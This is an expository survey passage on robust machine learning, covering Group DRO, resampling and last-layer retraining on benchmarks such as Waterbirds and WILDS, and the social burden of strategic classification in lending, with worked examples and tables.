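R_g is the risk on group g. The second player's best move is to put all the weight on the group with the highest risk. An earlier algorithm trained on whichever group was worst at each step. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this unstable in some settings and proposed changing the weights gradually instead.

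Their algorithm starts with equal weights and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random, with the same probability for each group, and draw a training case from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on that case.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the case, by an amount proportional to the group's new weight.

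In practice, each round uses a batch of cases and can update several groups. Suppose that fixed-machine and portable X-rays each have weight 0.5, that their losses are 0.1 and 0.9, and that η is 1. The new weights before rescaling are 0.5 × e^0.1 = 0.553 and 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.230. Dividing by their sum gives 0.31 and 0.69. If the losses stayed the same, the next round would change the weights to 0.17 and 0.83. When the losses on the two groups are equal, the weights stop changing.

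For convex losses, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the gap between the algorithm's worst-case loss and the lowest achievable one shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T, where T is the number of training rounds. The proof does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time.

A developer could also fix the weights in advance, for example by giving every group the same total weight. In the convex case, some fixed set of weights leads to the same model as DRO, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the DRO problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points in which every choice of fixed weights gives a worst-case loss of 1.0, while DRO reaches 0.6.

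### Networks that fit all their training data

Sagawa and colleagues tested Group DRO on three datasets in which a misleading clue usually agrees with the label:

- Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 images show a waterbird on land.
- CelebA has 162,770 photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Only 1,387 of the photographs show blond men.
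- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the first implies, contradicts or leaves open the second. Words such as "never" are common in contradictions. The smallest group has 1,521 pairs, in which such a word appears although the first sentence implies the second.

With ordinary settings, both ERM and Group DRO classified at least 99% of the training cases correctly in every group. The losses were then close to zero, so Group DRO's exponential update multiplied each group's weight by about 1, and there was almost no loss left to reduce. The network had learned the few unusual training cases without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

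Sagawa and colleagues therefore used much stronger regularization, meaning any restriction that stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. In one version they increased the penalty on large parameters by a factor of 1,000 or more, and in the other they stopped training early. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

| Training settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
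|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| Strong penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

Regularization alone made ERM worse on both image datasets. When a network cannot fit every case, ERM reaches the lowest average loss by getting the rare ones wrong. Under the strong penalty, ERM correctly classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images in Waterbirds, compared with 97.5% for Group DRO. Group DRO kept some of its benefit under the ordinary settings, gaining 17 points on Waterbirds.

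Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. With the strong penalty, the gap on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for a group of 56 images and 0.03 for the largest group, which has 3,498. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 4, the small groups improved at the expense of the large ones.

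### Resampling and refitting the last layer

Two sampling methods can provide much of Group DRO's benefit without its minimax game. Resampling draws training cases from every group equally often, which is the same as Group DRO with the weights fixed at their starting values. Subsampling discards cases until all groups are as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images on Waterbirds.

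A third method relies on a finding in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022). A network trained on Waterbirds with ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on images with the usual backgrounds and 93.7% on images with plain grey ones. For a network trained without any birds on the wrong background, the same change raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94%. The networks had therefore learned what the birds look like, but their last layer, which combines the learned features into a decision, gave too much weight to the background.

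Kirichenko and colleagues kept every layer except the last and fitted a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The new layer is an ordinary logistic regression with one setting to tune, and fitting it takes minutes on a single graphics processor. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets. The ERM, resampling and Group DRO figures come from Sagawa and colleagues, and the refitting figures from Kirichenko and colleagues.

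| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 (97.0) | 47.8 (94.9) | 66.4 (82.8) |
| Resampling | 88.0 (95.1) | 83.3 (92.9) | 64.8 (81.2) |
| Refitted last layer | 92.9 (94.2) | 88.3 (91.3) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| Group DRO | 91.4 (93.5) | 88.9 (92.9) | 77.7 (81.4) |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds, 41 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI, while lowering average accuracy by 3.5, 2.0 and 1.4 points. Resampling did almost as well on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI the network overfitted the rare group and did worse than ERM.

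These averages weight each group by its share of the training data, so they measure the drop in average accuracy when deployment has the same mixture of groups as training. If unusual cases are more common in deployment, the drop shrinks and can become a gain. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists average accuracies on Waterbirds of 84.1% for ERM and 88.8% for Group DRO. Group DRO's average is probably higher there because the paper's average gives more weight to birds on the wrong background.

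Refitting the last layer works only if the earlier layers have learned the right features. In one experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph of a car or truck in the bottom half. The photograph was the real clue, but the digit was easier to learn and always matched the label. The network did not learn the photographs well enough for a new last layer to recover them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that refitting can improve accuracy on the worst group in medical data but that the classifier remains susceptible to misleading clues.

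### Why unseen domains are harder

All of these tests use groups that appear in the training data. The WILDS benchmark also includes hospitals, laboratory batches and code repositories that are absent from it. Koh and colleagues used WILDS to compare ERM with Group DRO and two invariance methods, which are designed to make the network rely on relations that hold in every training domain.

CORAL penalizes differences between domains in the means and covariances of the network's features. Invariant risk minimization (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, penalizes features for which the best linear rule differs between domains. In their example with X₁ and X₂, the best rule gives X₂ a weight of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second, which is evidence that the relation with X₂ is unstable. The best rule that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both environments, so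 IRM favours that rule.

The table gives accuracy in percent on the WILDS test data.

| Task and shift | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Tumours, new hospital | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Genetic treatments, new batches | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Land use, later years, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
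| Star ratings, reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| Code completion, new repositories | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

DRO clearly improved worst-group accuracy only on the toxic comments, where every group appears in training, and average accuracy there fell from 92.2% to 89.9%. Most of the gain came from balancing the data, since sampling toxic and harmless comments equally often reached 69.2% worst-group accuracy without DRO. Balanced sampling also explains the gains for CORAL and IRM, because both implementations sampled the groups equally, and that alone reached 66.2%.

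All three methods scored below ERM on the new hospital, but accuracy varied so much between training runs that Group DRO's 2-point difference is weak evidence that it performs worse. Only CORAL on the wildlife photographs improved on ERM in a new domain, raising a score averaged over species from 31.0 to 32.8.

Group DRO guards against every mixture of the training groups, but a new hospital is usually not such a mixture. If its slides are stained darker than those at any training hospital, reweighting the old slides cannot reproduce them. Invariance methods could in principle help with new domains, but they can detect only instability that appears in the training data. If both of Arjovsky and colleagues' environments had σ² = 20, the best rule would be the same in both, and nothing in IRM's objective would favor X₁.

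Training for the worst domain can also emphasize the wrong domain. If one hospital's labels are unreliable, its loss stays high whatever the model learns, so training keeps giving that hospital more weight. Koh and colleagues suggest allowing for differences in difficulty between groups.

The WILDS comparison dates from 2020, but later tabular tests by Wang, Liu and colleagues are consistent with it. By contrast, Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 75.6% in one version of a tumour-slide test in Delzer and Bender's *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). The slides came from the same collection as those in WILDS, but here the two hospitals were known groups that appeared in both training and testing, in different proportions, and the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis.

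### Shifts inside a group

To test what happens when the cases within a group change, Jo and colleagues altered CelebA so that blond men wore glasses in the test set but not in the training set. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 89.3% on the original data to 59.8% on the changed data.

Their own method also guards against shifts within each group. Before computing the loss on a case, the algorithm moves the case's features a short distance in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The limit on this distance is larger for smaller groups. The algorithm then updates the group weights as in Group DRO. Worst-group accuracy on the changed data was 72.1%, and average accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 92.4% for Group DRO. When the waterbirds on land were waterfowl in training and seabirds in testing, the gain was smaller, with 93.7% against 91.7%.

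The developer still has to choose the distance. Li and colleagues find that DRO has the advantage over robust satisficing when the likely size of a shift is known but its direction is not.

Other variants change how much the weights can vary. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes group-conditional DRO, which also weights individual cases within groups, and quantile risk minimization. Quantile risk minimization replaces the maximum over training domains with a quantile, such as the 90th percentile, so a single extreme domain has less influence. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) starts from a form of Group DRO in which one parameter limits how unequal the weights can be. Developers normally tune such a parameter using the worst group's loss on separate validation data.

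Park and colleagues change the features instead. For each class, they compute how the average features differ between backgrounds, which gives a "spurious" direction. For each background, they compute how the average features differ between classes, which gives a "core" direction. They then add a term to the worst-group loss that discourages the last layer from following the first direction and encourages it to follow the second. In their theoretical model, the error on the worst group is normally

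Φ(½·s − ½·c)

where s and c measure the classifier's reliance on the spurious and core directions, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With s = 1 and c = 3, the error is Φ(−1), or about 16%. Reducing s to zero lowers it to about 7%.

Park and colleagues' method had the highest worst-group accuracy of those they compared on Waterbirds, at 91.2%, against 78.6% for Group DRO. They took the Group DRO figure from a 2023 benchmark, but Sagawa and colleagues reported 91.4% for Group DRO on the same dataset, and Jo and colleagues reported 90.6%. On Park and colleagues' other three image datasets, their method beat Group DRO by 0.5 to 2.4 points.

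Papers often copy baseline results from earlier work. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026), for example, still lists the 2019 Group DRO results. Small differences on Waterbirds deserve particular caution because the dataset mislabels three bird species. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger gain than most recent methods have achieved over Group DRO.

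### Missing labels and very small groups

Group DRO needs a group label for every training case. *ProME* (2026) notes that collecting these labels for a large dataset is costly or infeasible. It forms groups without them and chooses between candidate models after repairing their last layers.

An older approach, Just Train Twice, trains one model, finds the cases it gets wrong, and gives them more weight when training a second. In the results that Kirichenko and colleagues collected, it reached 81.1% accuracy on the worst group of CelebA and 88.0% on average. That average is about 7 points below ERM's, compared with 2 points for Group DRO. Newer methods that infer the groups reach nearly 90% on the worst group. However, almost all of these methods still use group labels in the validation data, which developers use to choose the settings.

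Delzer and Bender tested what happens when such data are scarce. Most of their training sets had 800 images, with 8 in each rare group, and the validation sets had 2 in each rare group. They first trained a network with ERM and then tried to correct it. They ran Group DRO and last-layer refitting once with true group labels and once with labels inferred by SpRAy, a tool that clusters cases by which parts of the image influenced the network. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent for five of their nine tests.

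| Task and misleading clue | Uncorrected | Group DRO, true labels | Refitting, true labels | Group DRO, inferred | Refitting, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background | 1.8 | 50.3 | 4.8 | 49.0 | 5.0 |
| Smiling faces, watermark | 7.3 | 4.8 | 34.1 | 40.8 | 18.8 |
| Blond hair, gender | 40.6 | 43.0 | 41.8 | – | – |
| Tumours, hospital | 42.1 | 75.6 | 60.5 | 38.6 | 57.5 |
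| Maturity of ovarian follicles, size | 48.1 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 59.3 | 66.7 |

Group DRO gained 2.4 points on the blond hair task, which is about 4 of the 165 blond men in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues gained 41 points on the same task with 1,387 blond men in training. They also started from a larger, pretrained network, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference. Refitting was at a disadvantage throughout because Delzer and Bender had no spare data for it and reused training images, 32 in most tests. It did best on the follicle data, where the smallest group had 93 training images.

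The inferred labels were often poor. SpRAy produced no usable labels in four of the nine tests, and at worst it correctly labelled only 20% of a rare group. Correcting the tumour classifier using Group DRO with SpRAy's labels made it slightly worse.

The smiling-face result is stranger because Group DRO did much better with inferred labels than with true ones. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals to the validation data. Accuracy on two images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so using it to choose a model is close to choosing at random.

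Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the method that did best overall in their study, does not use group labels. It alters images until the classifier changes its answer, and an expert then judges whether the true label has changed too. Images whose true label stays the same go into the training set. The method reached 67.9% on blond hair and 88.3% on the squares, but only 36.2% on the tumours. Bender helped develop it. In these tests, a second network trained on balanced data took the expert's place. Few developers have such a network, and those who do could use it as the classifier.

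## How people's responses shift the data: Milli et al. (2019)

Worst-case training assumes an opponent who picks whichever distribution makes the model's loss highest. Loan applicants, by contrast, want the loan and don't care whether the bank's predictions are right. They will change what the bank sees about them only if the loan is worth the trouble. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) made the same point about spam. Senders want profit, which is not the exact reverse of what an email provider wants, so a filter built for the worst case is often too pessimistic. Brückner and Scheffer modelled a provider that commits to a filter and senders who then adapt to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, used the same order of moves for people who want school places, jobs or loans. In their example, a school admits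 children by the number of books at home, which predicts success until parents fill the attic with unread books. For a broad class of assumptions about how hard it is for people to change their data, they gave an algorithm that finds a rule almost as accurate as any rule can be once people respond. The idea that publishing a rule changes the data it is applied to, and that its designer should plan for this, comes from these earlier papers.

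*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli et al., 2019) examines how people are affected when an institution designs its decision rule to anticipate gaming. It proves that, under certain assumptions about the cost of gaming, an institution can improve on the rule that ignores gaming only by making acceptance harder for people who deserve it.

### The model

An institution, such as a bank, publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features x. A person can change these features to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), which may be money, time or effort. Acceptance is worth 1, so a cost of 0.4 means 40% of the value of the loan to the applicant. The person's best response, Δ(x), is the x′ that maximizes

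f(x′) − c(x, x′)

where f(x′) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. People whom the rule already accepts change nothing. People whom it rejects will pay up to 1 to reach features that it accepts, and if that isn't enough, they also change nothing.

A change of features does not change the true label. An applicant who opens extra credit lines to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay than before. Institutional utility is the rule's accuracy after everyone has responded:

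institutional utility = P( f(Δ(X)) = Y )

This is one minus the performative risk of Perdomo and colleagues, with 0-1 loss.

The outcome likelihood, ℓ(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x), is the probability that a person with true features x has the positive label. Milli and colleagues assume that the cost of changing features is "outcome monotonic". Moving to features with the same or a lower likelihood costs nothing, while moving to a higher likelihood has a positive cost that increases as the starting likelihood falls or the target likelihood rises. Their justification is that repaying loans is harder than going bankrupt. The cost of a change then depends only on the likelihoods before and after it.

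A person's individual burden is the lowest cost at which that person could get accepted, which is zero for anyone the rule accepts already. Social burden is the average of this cost over the people whose true label is positive:

social burden = E[ min c(X, x′) | Y = 1 ], with the minimum over all x′ that f accepts

The average includes people who would give up because acceptance would cost them more than 1. Milli and colleagues prefer this measure because it does not depend on how people behave. They leave out people with a negative label because a loan can harm a borrower who goes on to default.

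### Every rule becomes a threshold

Under these assumptions, the only thing that matters about a bank's rule is the lowest outcome likelihood it accepts, even if the rule is a complicated function of dozens of features.

Suppose a rule accepts only applicants with likelihoods between 0.6 and 0.7. An applicant at 0.9 can move down to 0.65 at no cost, so the rule in effect accepts everyone above 0.6. Moving up has a cost, so an applicant at 0.5 who moves will go only as far as 0.6. Every applicant therefore gets the same decision at the same cost as under the rule "accept if the likelihood is at least 0.6". The same argument works for any other rule, with its lowest accepted likelihood as the threshold.

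This also means that a single loophole can undo a strict rule. If a learned classifier requires a repayment likelihood of 0.7 nearly everywhere but mistakenly accepts one odd combination of features whose holders repay 30% of the time, its effective threshold is 0.3. The mistake would barely affect held-out test results if few past applicants had that combination.

### Why a stricter threshold helps the institution and burdens true positives

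If nobody responded, the most accurate threshold would be 0.5, because the bank should accept exactly the applicants who are more likely than not to repay. Once people respond, that threshold also lets in applicants who started below 0.5 but could reach it, most of whom will not repay. Raising the threshold slightly excludes the weakest of them, so accuracy rises. It keeps rising until the weakest applicant who can still reach the threshold has a true likelihood of exactly 0.5. Beyond that point, the bank rejects applicants who are more likely than not to repay, and accuracy falls.

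Raising the threshold makes acceptance harder for everyone below it and doesn't make it easier for anyone. Some of the people below it are true positives, because Milli and colleagues assume that every outcome likelihood is above zero. Social burden therefore never falls as the threshold rises. Any threshold that is more accurate for the institution than a threshold of 0.5 must be above 0.5, and they prove that its social burden is also strictly higher.

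### A worked example

Suppose that applicants' true outcome likelihoods are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that a loan is worth 1 to each applicant, and that raising one's apparent likelihood costs 4 per unit. Nobody will then pay for an increase of more than 0.25, so a bank with threshold τ accepts everyone whose true likelihood is at least τ − 0.25.

If a is the lowest true likelihood that gets in, accuracy is the average of 1 − l over applicants below a and of l over the rest, which comes to ½ + a − a². Among applicants who will repay, the density at likelihood l is 2l, so the social burden is

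∫ 4(τ − l)·2l dl from 0 to τ = 4τ³/3

| Threshold | Lowest true likelihood that gets in | Accuracy | True positives who get in | Repayment rate of those who moved | Social burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, if nobody responded | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | – | 0.167 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 68.75% | 93.75% | 37.5% | 0.167 |
| 0.625 | 0.375 | 73.4% | 85.9% | 50% | 0.326 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 0.5625 |
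| 1 | 0.75 | 68.75% | 43.75% | 87.5% | 1.333 |

When applicants respond to a threshold of 0.5, the bank loses 6.25 points of accuracy. Raising the threshold to 0.75 restores all of the lost accuracy but increases the social burden from 0.167 to 0.5625. A threshold of 0.625 restores three-quarters of the lost accuracy with 40% of the extra burden, so restoring the last quarter adds the most burden on applicants per point of accuracy.

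With a threshold of 0.75, the bank accepts exactly the people it would have accepted at 0.5 without gaming, so its accuracy is the same. But applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 now pay 0.5 on average for a loan they would have got without paying. The higher threshold does not reduce gaming. At every threshold in the table, a quarter of all applicants move, and they pay 0.5 on average. Most of those who pay will default when the threshold is 0.5, while most will repay when it is 0.75.

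At a threshold of 0.75, true positives actually incur only 0.146 of the 0.5625 social burden. The rest is what acceptance would cost the true positives who start below 0.5 and give up. An alternative measure, which Milli and colleagues call social utility, excludes these hypothetical costs. It is the average benefit minus cost that true positives end up with, and it falls from 0.854 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.604 at 0.75, so the conflict with accuracy remains.

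Gains in accuracy over the 0.5 threshold raise the burden, but other gains can lower it. A bank that lowers its threshold from 0.9 to 0.75 raises its accuracy from 72.75% to 75% and cuts the burden from 0.972 to 0.5625. Any threshold above 0.75 is less accurate than 0.75 and imposes a larger burden. In their abstract, Milli and colleagues state the trade-off more broadly, as if every gain in accuracy raised the burden.

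Accuracy alone is also a poor guide to what a rule does to applicants. Thresholds of 0.5 and 1 are equally accurate, but the burden is eight times as high at 1. The lower threshold loses accuracy by accepting too many people who will default, and the higher one by rejecting too many who would have repaid. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) still use social burden as their measure and make the same observation about rules with similar accuracy. They also state as a known result that people's responses can only lower a rule's accuracy, but the example contradicts this. A threshold of 0.75 would be 68.75% accurate if nobody responded, and it is 75% accurate when people do, because most of those who make the effort to reach it will repay.

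When features are harder to game, an institution gains less accuracy from a stricter threshold, and each point gained adds more to the burden on true positives. If an increase in likelihood cost 10 per unit instead of 4, responses to a threshold of 0.5 would lower accuracy by only one point, to 74%. The bank could recover that point with a threshold of 0.6, but the burden would rise from 0.417 to 0.72. The added burden per point of accuracy would be almost five times as large as when the unit cost is 4.

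### Covariate shift or concept shift

Milli and colleagues describe the change in the data as "strategic covariate shift". *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) likewise describes a difference between the input distributions in training and in use. In the example, however, the relation between inputs and labels changes along with the inputs.

Before the bank publishes its rule, applicants whose features indicate a 0.5 likelihood of repayment repay half the time. After it publishes a threshold of 0.5, a quarter of all applicants have observed features that put them at exactly 0.5. Their true likelihoods range from 0.25 to 0.5, so they repay at an average rate of 0.375. The same observed features now correspond to a lower probability of repayment, which is concept shift. There is no shift in terms of people's true features, since their real circumstances haven't changed.

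If the bank assumed covariate shift, it would expect half of the people at 0.5 to repay and would predict an accuracy of 71.9%, but the actual accuracy is 68.75%. Importance weighting leads to the same error, as does any other method that holds P(Y | X) fixed.

In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) prove more generally that responses change both P(X) and P(Y | X) when the features only correlate with the outcome, because people who change their features keep their old labels. The shift is pure covariate shift when the features cause the outcome and are independent of any causes the institution cannot see. If moving up to 0.5 made applicants repay half the time, for example because they had paid off other debts, the forecast of 71.9% would be correct.

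### Stackelberg and Nash thresholds

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move first and the other responds. The Stackelberg threshold is the best one for an institution that moves first and correctly anticipates the responses. Here it is 0.75, the highest threshold that an applicant with a true likelihood of 0.5 would still make the effort to reach. In general it solves c(0.5, τ) = 1, so it depends on the cost function c but not on how many applicants there are at each likelihood. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm is designed to find this kind of solution.

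A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither side would gain by changing its own choice while the other's stayed fixed. To test a threshold, we take the features that people present in response to it and ask whether the bank would still want the same threshold for those features. Three kinds of people matter:

- People who were above the threshold from the start are more likely than not to repay as long as the threshold is at least 0.5, so the bank wants to accept them.
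- People who stayed below it because it was too expensive to reach must have likelihoods below 0.5, or the bank would want to let them in. This rules out thresholds above 0.75.
- People who moved up to the threshold must repay at least half the time, or the bank would want to reject them. They started between τ − 0.25 and τ, so their average repayment rate is τ − 0.125, which reaches 0.5 when τ is 0.625.

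The Nash thresholds in the example therefore run from 0.625 to 0.75. Milli and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Nash thresholds form an interval that begins no lower than 0.5 and ends at the Stackelberg threshold. Every other threshold in the interval has a lower social burden than the Stackelberg threshold. Earlier researchers had preferred Nash solutions because real people respond imperfectly, which makes the Stackelberg threshold stricter than necessary. Milli and colleagues add the lower social burden as a second reason to prefer Nash solutions.

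This argument is weaker for a bank that publishes its rule. At 0.625 the bank has no reason to change the threshold if it takes applicants' behaviour as given. But a bank that commits first knows that applicants will respond to its rule, and it can gain 1.6 points of accuracy by moving to 0.75. Brückner and Scheffer recommend Nash strategies only when the other side has no information about the model before it acts and there is a single equilibrium. Neither condition holds here. A bank that chooses 0.625 does so because it cares about its applicants or because a regulator requires it, not because the game forces it to.

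Milli and colleagues give several cases in which a threshold between 0.5 and the Stackelberg value makes sense. An aid organization that uses a classifier to find disaster victims should not require great effort from them to qualify, but it cannot ignore gaming because its supplies are limited. A university may stop asking for a standardized test that costs applicants hundreds of dollars if the scores hardly improve its admissions decisions.

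Keeping the threshold partly secret does not avoid the trade-off in the example. Suppose the bank announces only that its threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.75, and then uses 0.5. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that people prepare for the strictest rule in the announced range. Applicants between 0.5 and 0.75 would make the effort to reach 0.75, and those below 0.5 would give up. Accuracy would be 75% and the burden 0.5625, the same as with a published threshold of 0.75. Hiding how the rule weighs different features can help more. In simulations where the bank announced several possible rules, accuracy rose with the number of rules, while the burden first fell and then rose moderately.

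### Who bears the burden

The social burden can also differ between groups. Milli and colleagues define the social gap as the burden on a disadvantaged group b minus the burden on an advantaged group a, and they prove two theorems about it.

The first theorem covers groups with the same costs but different features. Let F_g(l) be the share of group g's true positives whose outcome likelihood is below l. Group b is disadvantaged in features if F_b(l) is above F_a(l) at every likelihood between 0 and 1, so that people in group b who will repay look like worse risks than people in group a who will repay. If costs are linear at k per unit of likelihood, then

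social gap = k · ∫ (F_b(l) − F_a(l)) dl from 0 to τ

This is k times the area between the two curves up to the threshold. The curves do not cross, so the area is positive and grows as the threshold rises. The theorem also covers many non-linear costs.

To see the size of the effect, let group a be the applicants in the example and group b have more people at low likelihoods, with density 2(1 − l). Both groups have a cost of 4 per unit.

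| Threshold | Burden on group a | Burden on group b | Social gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.208 |
| 0.625 | 0.326 | 0.671 | 0.346 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 1.055 | 0.492 |

At 0.75, the average cost of acceptance for people in group b who would repay is more than the loan is worth to them.

Such a disadvantage can exist even when both groups are equally qualified. Suppose an employer treats grammatical errors in an application as a sign of carelessness. Non-native speakers make such errors for another reason, so the employer rates a qualified non-native speaker as less likely to be qualified than a qualified native speaker.

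In the second theorem, the true positives in both groups have the same features, but every change costs group b κ times as much, with κ above 1. The gap in burden between the groups is (κ − 1) times the burden on group a. If κ is 1.5, the gap is 0.083 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.281 at 0.75. Milli and colleagues give the example of social media influencers, where wealthy people can buy followers and others have to gain them one at a time.

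Both theorems are about the gap in social burden between the groups. The gap in social utility is also never negative, but it doesn't always grow with the threshold. In the example with different features, it rises from 0.174 at a threshold of 0.5 to 0.284 at 0.75, then falls back to 0.174 at 1, where few people in either group get much benefit.

Equality of opportunity, a common fairness test, requires a classifier to accept the same share of actual positives in each group. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that this does not guarantee a small difference in burden, so the test may miss a social gap. If a bank accepts 80% of the good risks in both groups, the rejected 20% may be just below the threshold in one group and far below it in the other.

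Nearly identical people can also get different outcomes. At a threshold of 0.75, an applicant at 0.51 pays 0.96 and gets the loan. An applicant at 0.49 would have to pay 1.04, so pays nothing and gets no loan. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that, under their assumptions, every fixed threshold creates such a jump. They propose drawing the threshold at random from a spread of values, so that the expected decision changes gradually with a person's features. They tested this on 5,000 simulated applicants based on the credit scores Milli and colleagues used. The largest difference in expected outcome per unit of difference in features fell from 4.42 to 0.10, while the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell only from 0.986 to 0.975. The difference in acceptance rates between Black and white applicants stayed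 at about 35 percentage points. Randomizing also evens out only the chances, because once a threshold is drawn, near-identical people on either side of the jump still get different outcomes.

### The study of credit scores

Milli and colleagues illustrated the theorems with 301,536 American credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. The data include whether each person later defaulted, defined as falling 90 days or more behind on any debt within the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders typically require a score of 58 on this scale for a loan at the prime rate.

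The data support two of the model's assumptions. First, the probability of repayment rises with the score, so a threshold on the score works like a threshold on outcome likelihood. Second, Black borrowers were disadvantaged in features. Among people who repaid, they tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, and the share of repayers below any given score was at least as high for Black borrowers.

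The data contain no record of anyone changing a score in response to a lender's rule, or of what that would cost, so Milli and colleagues assumed that each additional point costs the same amount, α, whatever the starting score. They computed the social gap at every threshold from 0 to 100 for several values of α. The gap always grew with the threshold, and it grew faster when α was larger. Both results follow from the formula and the score distributions, since the gap is α times the area between the two curves. The study therefore shows that the conditions for an unequal burden exist in real lending data, but it does not measure the burden on anyone.

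Milli et al. also tried higher costs per point for Black borrowers, because earning more is one way to reduce debt and Black workers face a persistent wage gap. The social gap grew rapidly as the ratio between the two groups' costs increased. The wage gap is a plausible reason for the costs to differ, but nobody measured the ratio.

### One rule for groups with different costs

When costs differ between groups, no single threshold suits both. Suppose that the cost per unit of likelihood is 4 for group a and 6 for group b. The Stackelberg threshold is 0.75 for group a alone and 0.667 for group b alone. At a common threshold of 0.7, the bank accepts people in group a if their true likelihood of repaying is at least 0.45, but people in group b only if theirs is at least 0.533. It therefore accepts some people in group a who will probably default and rejects some in group b who will probably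 repay.

Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, independently proved a similar result and presented it at the same conference as Milli and colleagues. In their model, each group has its own true cut-off for qualification, but the institution must publish one rule for everyone, since the law often forbids separate rules for protected groups. They show that the only errors made by any rule worth choosing are accepting unqualified people from the group with lower manipulation costs and rejecting qualified people from the group with higher costs. This holds for a single feature with any increasing cost function, and for many features when costs are linear.

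Milli and colleagues need to assume that an applicant can move at no cost between any two sets of features with the same outcome likelihood. An applicant could then swap a good record of extracurricular activities for a higher test score. Hu and colleagues drop this assumption, objecting that nobody can make such a swap and that some features, such as last year's grades, cannot change at all. Their model instead gives each feature its own cost. The two models agree about the direction of the harm, which makes the conclusion more credible than either model would alone.

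Hu and colleagues prove that if the institution tries to help the disadvantaged group by paying part of its costs, some people in both groups can end up worse off and nobody better off except the institution. In their main example, the features of both groups are spread evenly from 0 to 1. People in group A are truly qualified from 0.4 upwards and people in group B from 0.3, and moving up always costs group B more. The institution chooses both the threshold and the size of the subsidy, taking into account the money it spends. The last two rows of the table apply their cost functions to two particular applicants.

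| | No subsidy | With the institution's best subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.398 | 0.546 |
| Share of costs that group B applicants pay themselves | 100% | 55.8% |
| Wrongly accepted in group A | 0.272 to 0.4 | nobody |
| Wrongly rejected in group B | nobody | 0.3 to 0.348 |
| Cost to a group B applicant at 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| Cost to a group A applicant at 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |

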